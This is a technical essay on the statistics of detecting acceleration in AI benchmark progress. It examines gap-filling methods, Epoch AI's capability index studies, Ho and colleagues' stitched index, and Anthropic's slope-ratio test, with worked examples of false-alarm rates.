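Grouping releases by month or quarter fills many of the gaps in the score matrix. If each model has a 20% chance of being scored on a benchmark, and six models come out in a quarter, the chance of at least one score that quarter is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. This assumes that the gaps are independent. Longer periods do not help once evaluators have stopped using a benchmark.

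Averaging scores by quarter makes the break date less precise. If every score jumps by 6 points one month into a quarter, and releases are evenly spread, that quarter's average rises by only 4 points. The other 2 points appear in the next quarter. One sudden jump then looks like two steps or a short period of faster growth, which makes level and slope breaks harder to distinguish. Because releases may be unevenly spread within a quarter, the analyst should date each average by the mean release date of its models instead of the middle of the quarter.

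Averages over smaller groups are also noisier, since the average of n independent scores with standard deviation σ has standard error σ/√n. In Epoch AI's table, the quarterly count ranges from 6 models in early 2023 to 24 in the second quarter of 2026. If scores were equally spread out in both quarters, the later average would have half the standard error of the earlier one. A test that treats the two averages as equally precise gives too much weight to the smaller group. Weighting each average by n corrects this.

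Quarterly maximums are harder to compare because group size affects their expected value as well as their noise. On average, the best of 6 models is 1.27σ above the trend, and the best of 24 is 1.95σ above it. The standard deviation of the maximum also shrinks as the group grows, from 0.70σ for 4 models to 0.54σ for 16. Weighting by group size does not remove the difference in expected values.

### Epoch AI's April 2026 study

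Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most direct test of how these choices affect an estimate of acceleration. It used four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML V2. The study extended the capabilities index back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. The mathematics index combined answers to individual questions from several tests, using a model that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each AI system's ability.

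Epoch AI prepared each measure in four ways. The first kept record-setting models and the second kept named flagship releases. The third, the daily maximum, gave every day the best score available by then. The fourth drew straight lines between consecutive records and read off a value for each day. To each version, Epoch AI fitted eight curves:

| Curve | Form | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant |
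| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump and a change of slope |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a breakpoint | Constant, or a change at an estimated date |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Slowly increasing |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steadily increasing |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Increasing |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Increasing in proportion to its own size |
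| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Unbounded at a finite date |

The study compared the curves by expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later scores, then added one observation and repeated this. The first training window ended in January 2024 for METR's horizon, June 2024 for the capabilities index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch AI chose in advance to focus on the root mean squared error over the next six months. It also computed errors for the next observation and for 3, 9 and 12 months.

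Three measures showed acceleration (the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index), and the reasoning split predicted best across them. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break. The reasoning split divides models by type, so it does not estimate a break date. Reasoning and non-reasoning models overlapped for several months, and other changes, such as heavier use of reinforcement learning, happened in the same period.

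A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on this setting. Another possible explanation is that the benchmark has only a year of scores from before reasoning models. If scores are equally frequent and noisy, a slope fitted to one year has about four times the standard error of one fitted to two and a half years, roughly the span of the earlier data in the capabilities index. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking of answers makes reinforcement learning easier, so their acceleration may not extend to other skills.

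The four preparations agree, so it is unlikely that one choice of models produced the main conclusions. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be, because three of the preparations start from the same record-setting models and only the named releases use a different selection. All four use release dates, so none of them tests whether delays before release changed.

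Epoch AI says daily interpolation avoids "the issue where a higher cadence of releases mechanically looks like faster progress". This is true of the weight each period receives. If one year has 2 releases and the next has 12, the second year supplies 86% of the observations in a release-by-release analysis but only half in a daily one. Equal weighting matters most when no candidate curve is exactly right, because the busiest period can otherwise determine which curve fits best. Interpolation also avoids a problem with the daily maximum, which stays flat between releases and so falls further behind a rising trend when releases are far apart.

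Interpolation does not remove the bias from taking a maximum. Suppose releases increase from 4 to 16 per quarter while the trend stays the same, and progress is fast enough that only the current quarter's models compete for the record. The records move up by 0.74σ relative to the trend, and so does the interpolated line, because it passes through them. The interpolated daily values add no new measurements, so treating them as independent would make the standard errors too small.

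The study's validation method compares forecasts and doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which is how often it would find acceleration in a series that had none. The same releases appear in several overlapping test periods, so a curve that happens to fit a few models well can rank first repeatedly. To check the stability of its rankings, Epoch AI dropped single observations or, for daily data, blocks covering 10% of the series. It included a curve in the best-performing set if the curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. This 5% threshold reflects how easily the ranking changes when data are removed and is not a false-alarm rate.

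An analyst could estimate the false-alarm rate by simulating steady progress with realistic release dates and noise, then repeating the whole procedure, including the selection of record-setting models. The rate is the share of simulations in which the procedure selects an accelerating curve. It could be well above 5%, because five of the eight curves allow progress to speed up but not to slow down, which gives random noise several ways to look like acceleration.

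## What happens to a test when the gaps are filled in?

Most changepoint software needs a complete table, so analysts often fill the empty cells before running a test. Epoch AI's daily interpolation is a simple case. The filled values come from other scores, but the software treats them as measurements. This can distort the shape of a series and the estimate of its noise.

### Three ways to fill the same gaps

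In the three-benchmark example, six models came out at months 0, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 18, and seven of the 18 scores were missing. Suppose Benchmarks A, B and C start at 50, 30 and 10, and each rises by one point a month with no noise and no break. Carry-forward fills a gap with the benchmark's most recent observed score. Linear interpolation uses the value on a straight line between the observed scores on either side. Mean filling uses the average of the benchmark's observed scores.

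| Missing score | True value | Carry-forward | Linear interpolation | Mean filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, month 10 | 60 | 59 | – | 53.5 |
| A, month 18 | 68 | 59 | – | 53.5 |
| B, month 2 | 32 | 30 | 32 | 37.8 |
| B, month 9 | 39 | 33 | 39 | 37.8 |
| C, month 0 | 10 | – | – | 22.3 |
| C, month 2 | 12 | – | – | 22.3 |
| C, month 3 | 13 | – | – | 22.3 |

Carry-forward holds A at 59 from month 9 on, so a steady series seems to stop improving. The same thing happens whenever evaluators retire a benchmark. If they retire several at about the same time, a joint test will find a shared slowdown that never happened. On B, carry-forward hides progress until the next score arrives, so the series jumps seven points between months 9 and 10.

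Interpolation recovers both of B's missing scores because progress here follows a straight line, but only if it uses the release dates. Software that treats releases as equally spaced would put B at 36.5 in month 9, halfway between 33 and 40, instead of at 39. Interpolation also makes a sudden jump inside a gap look like gradual growth. If B jumped by 6 points in month 6, its score in month 10 would be 46, and the interpolated line would show seven months of growth at almost 1.9 points a month instead of 1.

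The other five gaps have a score on only one side, so interpolation cannot fill them. Extending the trend could, but that would require assuming that the trend did not change, which is the hypothesis being tested.

Mean filling distorts the scores most in this example. It makes A fall by 5.5 points at month 10 and C fall by 3.3 points at month 9. The average of the three benchmarks should rise by 18 points over the 18 months, but after mean filling it rises by only 9.

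### Interpolation and the standard error

Real scores are noisy, and interpolation changes the noise. Suppose two neighbouring scores, y₀ and y₁, have independent noise of variance s². A point a fraction w of the way between them gets the value

x = (1 − w)·y₀ + w·y₁

The variance of its noise is therefore

Var(x) = ((1 − w)² + w²)·s²

This equals s² at either end and s²/2 in the middle. Averaged over the gap, it is

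s² · ∫₀¹ (1 − 2w + 2w²) dw = (2/3)·s²

An analyst who estimates the noise from a densely interpolated series will therefore underestimate its variance by about a third. Dezhbakhsh and Levy (1994) derived a more general formula that allows for correlated noise in *Periodic properties of interpolated time series*. They warned that conventional tests may be invalid on interpolated data because each point's variance depends on its position in the gap.

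The larger problem is correlation. Two points at fractions w and v of the same gap depend on the same two scores, and their covariance is

Cov = ((1 − w)(1 − v) + w·v)·s²

In a three-month gap filled with daily values, the errors on neighbouring days have a correlation above 0.999, so each extra day adds almost no information. An error in one real score also spreads across the gaps on both sides, so a single score that is high by chance can look like months of consistently high results.

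Suppose an analyst has 17 scores, the number in Epoch AI's April 2024 frontier series, and interpolates them to 1,460 daily values over four years. The usual formula divides the noise standard deviation by √1460, although the data contain only 17 independent errors. The standard error is then too small by a factor of about

√(1460/17) ≈ 9.3

If the analyst also estimates the noise from the interpolated values, the factor rises to about 11. Even with the smaller factor, a nominal 5% two-sided test for a level break at a date chosen in advance would falsely detect a break in more than 80% of series without one.

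To give each period equal weight without inventing data, an analyst can weight each real score by half the combined length of the gaps on either side. This gives almost the same average as daily interpolation, and the analyst can then compute the standard error from the 17 real scores.

Interpolation also hides short-run movement. *Interpolation and Prewar-Postwar Output Volatility and Shock-Persistence Debate* (Dezhbakhsh and Levy, 2026) studied five common models of economic series. In all five, interpolation reduced changes from one period to the next and made shocks appear to last longer. Some economists had suspected that interpolated records explained why the US economy looked more volatile before the First World War than after the Second. The result implies that interpolation instead made the difference look smaller than it was.

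The effect of filling gaps depends on their length, so it changes if developers start releasing models more often. If capability follows a random walk, moving by an independent random amount each day, interpolating across a gap of n days divides the variance of the daily changes by n. Records in Epoch AI's table came every 53 days for reasoning models instead of every 80, so the variance of the daily changes would be about 1.5 times as high for those models, even if only the release schedule had changed. A test that looks for any change in a series, including its variability, could report this as a break.

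### Correlation between series with different dates

A joint test also requires an estimate of how strongly its series move together, and carry-forward tends to hide this. Suppose general AI capability fluctuates around its trend and every benchmark moves with it. In the three-benchmark example, A and B both have scores in month 3, but A's next score is in month 9 and B's is in month 10. Carry-forward records all of A's change since month 3 in month 9, and all of B's in month 10. The two series therefore change at different times, and someone comparing them release by release would conclude that they were unrelated.

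Finance researchers call this the Epps effect. In 1979, Epps found that the measured correlation between stocks was lower when he calculated price changes over shorter intervals. Münnix, Schäfer and Guhr (2009), in *Compensating asynchrony effects in the calculation of financial correlations*, explain how trading at different times contributes to it. After carry-forward, each measured change covers the period between two actual trades, and these periods differ between stocks. Only the overlap between the periods contains shared movement, so the measured correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the fraction of time that overlaps.

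Chang, Pienaar and Gebbie (2020), in *Using the Epps effect to detect discrete processes*, give a formula for a simple case. Observations of each series arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the analyst carries them forward onto a grid with steps of length Δ. If the true correlation is c, then

measured correlation = c · (1 − (1 − e^(−λΔ)) / (λΔ))

For two benchmarks that each get a new score every two months on average, with a true correlation of 0.5, the formula gives these values:

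| Grid step | Measured correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.11 |
| 3 months | 0.24 |
| 12 months | 0.42 |

A finer time grid understates the correlation more, even though it looks more precise. Hayashi and Yoshida (2005) proved in *On covariance estimation of non-synchronously observed diffusion processes* that, with random observation times, the measured covariance falls towards zero roughly in proportion to the grid step as the step gets smaller.

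Their alternative, now called the Hayashi-Yoshida estimator, uses no grid and fills no gaps. It takes the change between each pair of consecutive observations in one series and multiplies it by every change in the other series whose time interval overlaps. The sum of these products estimates the covariance. In the example, A's changes cover months 0–2, 2–3 and 3–9, and B's cover 0–3, 3–10 and 10–18. Three pairs overlap:

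- A's 0–2 with B's 0–3
- A's 2–3 with B's 0–3
- A's 3–9 with B's 3–10

The method works because movements in separate periods are independent, so only the shared movement in each overlap contributes to the expected product. The overlaps in this example cover months 0 to 9 without gaps or repetition, so the sum counts all the shared movement in that period exactly once.

For AI scores, the analyst should first subtract each benchmark's trend, because two rising series would otherwise produce positive products even if their deviations were unrelated. The proof that the estimator converges on the true covariance requires observation dates to be independent of the values, which fails if developers release models when they score well. It also requires the gaps between observations to shrink towards zero, but AI benchmarks often go months without a new score. With three products, the estimate would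 be extremely noisy. The estimator also misses correlation when one series follows the other after a delay, as Chang and colleagues note. If both benchmarks score the same model, the products include that model's release effect, which the estimator cannot separate from lasting changes in capability.

Even a rough estimate may be better than assuming independence. Suppose a test adds up standardized break estimates from ten series, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with every other. The variance of the sum is

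10 + 10 · 9 · 0.5 = 55

Under independence, the variance of the sum would be 10. A two-sided 5% test that assumes independence therefore sets its threshold at 1.96·√10, or 6.2. But the true standard deviation of the sum is 7.4, so the test's false-alarm rate is about 40%. Setting the threshold with the correlation of 0.11 from the monthly carry-forward series lowers this rate only to 24%.

### Mean filling and local averaging in simulations

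In *Graph-Based Change-Point Detection for Partially Observed High-Dimensional Data*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how filling in missing values affects two existing changepoint tests. They simulated sequences of 200 observations with 50 values each, much like 200 releases scored on 50 benchmarks, and deleted 30% of the values at random. One test links similar observations in a graph and counts the links on each side of a candidate date. The other, E-Divisive, compares distances between observations.

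With mean filling, false-alarm rates stayed close to the intended 5%, but power fell:

| Test and type of change | Power, complete data | Power, 30% missing and mean-filled |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-based test, change in level | 84% | 57% |
| Graph-based test, change in spread | 75% | 59% |
| E-Divisive, change in level | 46% | 24% |
| E-Divisive, change in spread | 36% | 29% |

Mean filling causes only part of the loss in power, because any method would have 30% less data. In a simple comparison of two averages, losing 30% of the data would lower power from 84% to about 70%. The rest of the drop to 57% probably comes from the filled values, which are the same before and after the break and so make the two periods look more alike.

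Local averaging replaces a missing value with the average of its nearest observed neighbours in the sequence. It can produce many false alarms, even though it mostly avoids mixing values from before and after a break. When Liu and Chen averaged two, four or six neighbours and then used each test's ordinary threshold, the false-alarm rates were between 98% and 100%. Even with only 10% of values missing, they were between 29% and 46%.

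These false alarms arise because local averaging makes neighbouring observations resemble each other, and a run of similar observations looks like a separate period. The ordinary threshold is calculated for data in which neighbouring observations are no more alike than distant ones. Shuffling the filled data gives a threshold that is too low, because it breaks up the runs. The analyst has to shuffle the original observations together with their gaps and refill the gaps after every shuffle, as Liu and Chen's own test does. Mean filling avoids the problem because a benchmark's average is the same in any order.

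Carry-forward and linear interpolation also depend on the order of the scores, so they need the same care. But as with the butterfly test, shuffling AI scores would remove their trend.

Mean filling kept its false-alarm rate in these simulations partly because the gaps were scattered at random. Londschien, Kovács and Bühlmann (2019), in *Change point detection for graphical models in the presence of missing values*, also deleted values in blocks, as happens when several sensors fail together. Mean filling then tended to produce false breaks that followed the pattern of the gaps. A filled block has no variation and no correlation with other series, so the variance and correlations of the filled data change at its edges. Retired and new benchmarks leave similar blocks of missing scores in the score matrix.

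Tecuapetla-Gómez, Villamil-Cortez and Cruz-López (2019), in *On the potential of BFAST for monitoring burned areas*, tested two other fillings. BFAST is a method for finding breaks in satellite records of vegetation. They simulated series of 322 readings over 14 years, deleted readings at random, and filled the gaps with straight lines or with splines, which are smooth curves through the observed points. In one set of simulations with no break in the trend, BFAST reported breaks at these rates:

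| Readings missing | Linear filling | Spline filling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| 40% | 35.5% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 66.6% | 39.0% |
| 60% | 86.6% | 53.9% |

These errors are false alarms, although the paper calls them "false negatives". BFAST adds up the residuals in a moving window, and filling makes neighbouring residuals similar, so their sums vary more than the test allows for. With 60% of values missing, tripling the window length lowered the false alarm rate to 36% for linear filling and 15% for splines. Splines had a larger advantage when the seasonal swings were bigger, probably because straight lines cut off the seasonal peaks. AI benchmarks have no seasons, so that advantage may not apply to them.

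Filling also made the break date less accurate. When the series contained one real break and BFAST found one, the chance that it gave the exact date was close to the share of readings that remained. That chance was about 70% with 30% missing. With 60% missing, it was 42% for linear filling and 37% for splines, so the method that best avoided false alarms was not the best for dating a break. Both methods did badly when more than half the readings were missing, and more than half of the AI score matrix is also missing.

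### Completing the matrix from other benchmarks

Low-rank matrix completion fills a gap from a model's scores on other benchmarks, without using dates. It assumes that a few hidden quantities explain most of the matrix. With two of them, the score of model m on benchmark b is approximately

score(b, m) ≈ μ_b + u_b1·v_m1 + u_b2·v_m2

Here μ_b is the benchmark's baseline, the two v values describe the model, and the two u values describe how scores on the benchmark depend on them. An algorithm chooses the values that best fit the observed scores, then uses them to calculate the missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two such quantities capture most of the structure in their score matrix.

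The papers that fill in missing scores aim to predict roughly where a model would score, which is easier than finding a break. They also note that standard guarantees for matrix completion assume every cell is equally likely to be observed, whereas popular models and benchmarks have far more scores than others. Accuracy checks have a related weakness, since they test predictions only against known scores. For example, *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) uses a model's available scores on 1 to 15 selected tasks to predict its other known scores.

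The same paper notes that there is no ground truth for scores nobody has measured, so its checks cover only the cells that someone chose to test and publish. If developers withhold bad results, a completion method can look accurate and still overestimate the missing scores.

Filling in the gaps also makes a few measurements look like many. Ho and colleagues' matrix has about seven scores per model across 38 benchmarks. Suppose a single hidden quantity explains all the benchmarks equally well, and each score has independent noise of variance s². The average of a model's completed scores then depends only on its seven real scores and has variance s²/7. If all 38 scores were treated as independent, the test would use a variance of s²/38, making the standard error 2.3 times too small. A nominal 5% two-sided test would then have a false-alarm rate of about 40%.

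Filling in missing scores can also spread a local break to every series. Suppose a new model has only two scores, both on coding benchmarks and both 10 points above the trend. If the algorithm uses a single hidden quantity for general capability, it estimates a higher value for that quantity and raises the model's other 36 scores as well. All 38 series then seem to break together, although the evidence comes from two coding scores. A second hidden quantity helps only if earlier data already separate coding from other skills and the new model has enough scores to tell them apart.

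### What multiple imputation repairs

All the methods so far put one value in each gap and then treat it as known. Multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin developed after his work on the causes of missing data, fills the table several times. Each version draws the missing scores at random from the range that a statistical model considers plausible. The analyst runs the same analysis on every version and averages the estimates. With M versions, the variance of the average is

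T = W + (1 + 1/M)·B

W is the average variance from the separate analyses, and B is the variance between their estimates. If the gaps matter little, the versions give similar estimates and B is small.

For example, suppose five filled-in versions of the data give level breaks of 3.1, 1.2, 2.4, 0.6 and 2.7 points, each with a standard error of 1. An analyst who had only the first version would see a break of more than three standard errors. The average of the five breaks is 2.0. The variance between versions, B, is about 1.1, so the total variance, T, is about 2.3 and the standard error is 1.5. The average break is therefore 1.3 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence of a break.

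Multiple imputation therefore corrects the false precision that comes from treating filled values as data, if the model behind the draws is right. For a changepoint test, that model has to allow for a break. Suppose scores rise by 10 points at some date, 60% of the later scores are missing, and the model draws the missing ones from the old trend. The later scores will then average only 4 points above that trend, however many filled datasets the analyst creates. Londschien and colleagues call this a "chicken and egg" problem, because ordinary filling methods need data without a break, and finding the break requires filled data.

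The draws also have to preserve the links between benchmarks. If the model fills in each benchmark separately, it leaves out the release effect, and the filled series look more independent than the benchmarks really are. Standard versions of the method assume that scores are missing at random, so they do not correct for results that developers withhold.

Rubin's formula applies to an estimate at one date, but a search for the break date uses the largest result from many dates, which does not follow the usual normal distribution. The test therefore still has to be calibrated by simulation, and each simulation has to repeat the whole imputation.

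## How well does a single stitched index detect a break?

A stitched index gives the analyst one long series to test for a break. It uses only the scores that exist, so the analyst doesn't have to fill in missing ones. Much of the published evidence that AI progress has sped up relies on such an index.

### How the index works

Ho and colleagues predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

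C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α_b is a slope that controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The predicted score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. Fitting minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty on large parameter values. The fit does not use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

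The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore anchor the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI's public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Shifting or stretching the scale does not affect the slope ratio, which is the pace after a break divided by the pace before it.

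After anchoring, the index has 253 unknowns and 1,324 scores, or about five scores per unknown, but the scores are not equally informative. If α is 1, a one-point error in a score of 50% changes the estimated capability by 0.04 units, or about four weeks of progress at the paper's average rate. The same error changes it by four and a half months at a score of 95%, and by almost two years at 99%. The least-squares fit gives scores this close to 100% little influence, but if a model has no other scores, its estimated capability will be very uncertain.

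The index predicts scores fairly well. On average, it explains 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. When benchmarks were dropped at random, the estimated pace of frontier progress mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, with a median of 0.54.

The remaining errors follow a pattern because a single number cannot capture a model being better at some tasks than others. Claude models tend to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and to fall short on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. If evaluators add more coding benchmarks, models that are good at coding will score higher on the index. According to the paper, just splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

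### Linking benchmarks that share few models

Earlier sections used an example with three benchmarks and six models. Suppose capability rises by 0.1 units a month, all three slopes are 1, and the difficulties of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2. The formula gives these scores:

| | Month 0 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 9 | Month 10 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
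| Benchmark A | 50% | 55% | 57% | 71% | – | – |
| Benchmark B | 27% | – | 33% | – | 50% | 69% |
| Benchmark C | – | – | – | 25% | 27% | 45% |

An analyst who knew the slopes could work out the difficulties by hand. The month 0 model scores 50% on A, so its capability equals A's difficulty, which is 0. It scores 27% on B, which puts it one unit below B's difficulty, so B's difficulty is 1. The month 10 model scores 50% on B and 27% on C, so its capability is 1 and C's difficulty is 2. These two models link A to C through B, although neither took both A and C. The month 9 model took both, and its scores also put C two units above A.

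In practice the slopes are unknown too. Converting between two benchmarks then requires estimating both an offset and a scale factor, which takes two shared models. The models from months 0 and 3 determine the conversion between A and B, those from months 10 and 18 determine the conversion between B and C, and the month 9 model is the only check. In total there are 11 scores and 10 unknowns. Ho and colleagues require at least four scores per model, which would exclude all six models.

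An error in a link can create a false slope break as well as a false level break. Suppose the month 3 model scores three points too high on B. It came out soon after the month 0 model, so this error makes B look about 45% more sensitive to capability than it is. If B is the only link, growth between months 10 and 18 then appears about 30% too slow. The month 9 model would only partly correct this.

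### Testing the index on simulated breaks

Ho and colleagues tested whether their index could detect a doubling in the pace of progress. They simulated models whose capabilities rose steadily until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and faster afterwards. Their example has 600 models with release dates drawn at random over ten years, and 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rises steadily. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores below 5% or above 95%.

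They then estimated the index from the remaining scores, kept mainly the record-setting models, and fitted two line segments with an estimated break date. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes exceeded a threshold. When noise was moderate and every model accelerated, the method detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months.

The method also detected many accelerations that had not happened. In simulations with steady progress, the false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose one check in ten coincides with a real doubling, and the method detects 90% of those. In 100 checks it would raise 9 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so about one alarm in five would be real. The paper recommends the method only for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation.

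A likely reason for the high rate is that the threshold applies to the ratio itself and takes no account of its standard error. If n models are spread evenly over T years, and their capabilities scatter around the trend with standard deviation s, the fitted slope has standard error

s·√12 / (T·√n)

Suppose the trend is steady at 0.55 units a year, with 60 models a year and s = 0.2, four times the paper's example value. If the break date is chosen in advance and the earlier slope is known, the chance that the later slope looks at least twice as steep is 22% after three months and 1.5% after six. A twofold threshold is therefore far too lenient at three months and strict at six. Both chances are higher if the break date is found by searching.

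False alarms also make the detection times hard to interpret, because an alarm soon after a break may have been due to chance. This might explain why the size of the acceleration made little difference. The method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly faster than a twofold or eightfold one, whereas raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

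### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated release dates are evenly spread on average, without the clusters and long gaps of real ones. Each model's benchmarks are chosen at random, whereas real evaluators test new models mostly on new benchmarks. The simulation also omits developers' choices about what to report and when to release.

The simulated scores also follow the index's own formula. Noise is added to each model's capability, so it acts as a release effect, but the paper describes no separate error in individual scores and no models that specialise. Real benchmarks fit the formula less well, which makes them harder to link. The paper's printed equation also omits the noise after the break. This may be a misprint, but if the code omitted it too, detection would have been easier than it should be.

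The rule that drops scores outside 5% to 95% partly reproduces benchmark turnover, because weak models lose their scores on hard benchmarks and strong models lose theirs on easy ones. But it also removes the near-zero scores that probably make the newest real benchmarks look harder than they are.

Whether the rule drops a score depends on the score itself, so the scores are not missing at random. This does little harm when scores follow the formula exactly, but real scores contain errors. Suppose a model's expected score on a benchmark is 95% and its actual score varies around that with a standard deviation of 2 points. The rule keeps only scores at or below 95%, which average 93.4%. With a slope of 1, that lowers the capability implied by this benchmark by 0.29 units, or about six months of progress. On real data, the rule would therefore lower the estimated capability of strong models on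 benchmarks they had nearly mastered.

### The April 2024 break

When applied to real scores, Ho and colleagues' method placed a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95. This was just below the paper's threshold of 2, so it did not count as a detection. An unbiased estimate of a true doubling would fall below 2 about half the time, so the narrow miss is not evidence against an acceleration. Including the paper's sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

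Epoch AI later repeated the analysis on its public index, using the 17 record-setters among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the best fit. Growth was 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 afterwards, a ratio of 1.85.

To decide whether the break was worth including, Epoch AI compared the two-segment fit with a single line using two standard criteria. Leaving out constants, they are

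AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

Here n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of fitted parameters. Lower values are better. Both criteria reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters.

| | k | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two segments | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI converted these differences into evidence ratios of 13.5 (AIC) and 5.7 (BIC) in favour of a break. But AIC penalises complex models too little in small samples. With 17 data points, the usual correction, which also counts the noise variance as a parameter, reduces the AIC ratio from 13.5 to about 2.

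The penalty for the break date is also questionable. The two-segment model has two extra parameters, the change in slope and the date, and the criteria penalise them equally. But if progress was steady, the date has no true value, and the theory behind the criteria's penalties no longer applies. The search then picks whichever date best fits the noise. This favours the two-segment model, though less than 5,000 separate tests would, because neighbouring dates give almost identical fits.

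An ordinary F-test gives a p-value of about 0.007, assuming that April 2024 was chosen in advance and the errors are independent. The true p-value is higher because the date was found by searching, so the test needs a corrected threshold. The acceleration could well remain significant after that correction, but the published ratios overstate the evidence for it.

Epoch AI also resampled its frontier series 2,000 times. The two-segment model had the lower AIC in 90% of the resamples and the lower BIC in about 80%. A resample of 17 points contains only about 11 distinct ones, and the repeats are counted as extra evidence, which favours the more flexible model. More importantly, every resample comes from the series in which Epoch AI found the break, so these percentages do not show how often a steady trend would produce the same result.

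A second resampling drew from all the models and selected new record-setters each time. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the break date. The break-date interval ends about three weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model in the table. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because the two segments have to meet, and a sudden jump in September 2024 could therefore pull the estimated break earlier.

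The earlier slope depends heavily on a few old models. The record rose from 104.0 to 118.6 between December 2021 and March 2022, then by only about 4 points a year until it reached 127.3 in April 2024. The estimate of 8.3 points a year combines the fast rise with the slower one, so a single line fits the period before the break poorly. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 did not substantially change its conclusions.

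### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) applied the method to a single company. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and the slope ratio is part of the company's evidence on whether a model has crossed it. Its version of the index, the Anthropic ECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal scores to the public ones, so its values are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

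Anthropic kept only its own record-setting models and placed the break at each of the last three before Mythos Preview in turn. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. In the card, Anthropic says the result is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, most of which were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

A single jump can produce a range like this. According to Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company's frontier had risen by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, based on eight models, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line. Suppose models come out every two months and all lie exactly on the trend except the last, which is 5.8 points above it. If the analyst keeps the earlier line fixed and fits the later one by least squares from the break, the ratios are:

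| Position of the break | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| One model before the last | 3.6 |
| Two models before the last | 2.0 |
| Three models before the last | 1.5 |

The underlying pace never changes in this example. The slope ratio is high because a line that starts on the old trend must be steeper to reach the last point, and it is highest when little time separates the start of the line from that point. The ratio therefore cannot separate a level break from a slope break when only the newest model is above the trend.

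The next record-setting model helped to distinguish an upward shift in the trend from a steeper trend. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gave Mythos 5 a score of 161.3, against 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was above the old trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been, and Anthropic concluded that the trend had shifted up without getting steeper. The gain of 2.4 points in the nine weeks between the two models' system cards is equivalent to about 14 points a year, almost exactly the old pace.

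But that estimate is very imprecise. If the errors in the two scores were independent, their published intervals would imply a standard error of about 15 points a year, so the data are also compatible with a doubled pace. Some of the errors are shared and cancel out, which would make the comparison more precise, but two models are still too few to estimate a slope well.

Later models could not change the ratio because Anthropic counts only those that advance its frontier. Claude Opus 4.7 was 1 point above the old trend. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 155.5, based on 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25, while Mythos Preview scored 158.3 on the same 11. Both Opus models were on the old trend but below the record, so neither entered the calculation. After a jump of 5.8 points, a model on the old trend needs about five months to catch up with the record, and until then no on-trend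 release can lower the ratio. Leaving these models out can be justified because the Opus line is separate from Mythos, but the rule still removes evidence that progress has returned to its earlier path.

The rule also left room for judgment. Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, the highest value at the time, but Anthropic treated it as a non-frontier model because its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. It was the first Opus model above the trend. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and did not interpret this as a further acceleration.

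The Mythos Preview card describes the test as a way to rule out AI-driven acceleration, since AI cannot have sped up overall progress much if that progress has not sped up. This works only if the test has enough power to detect a speedup, which is far from certain with about nine record-setting models.

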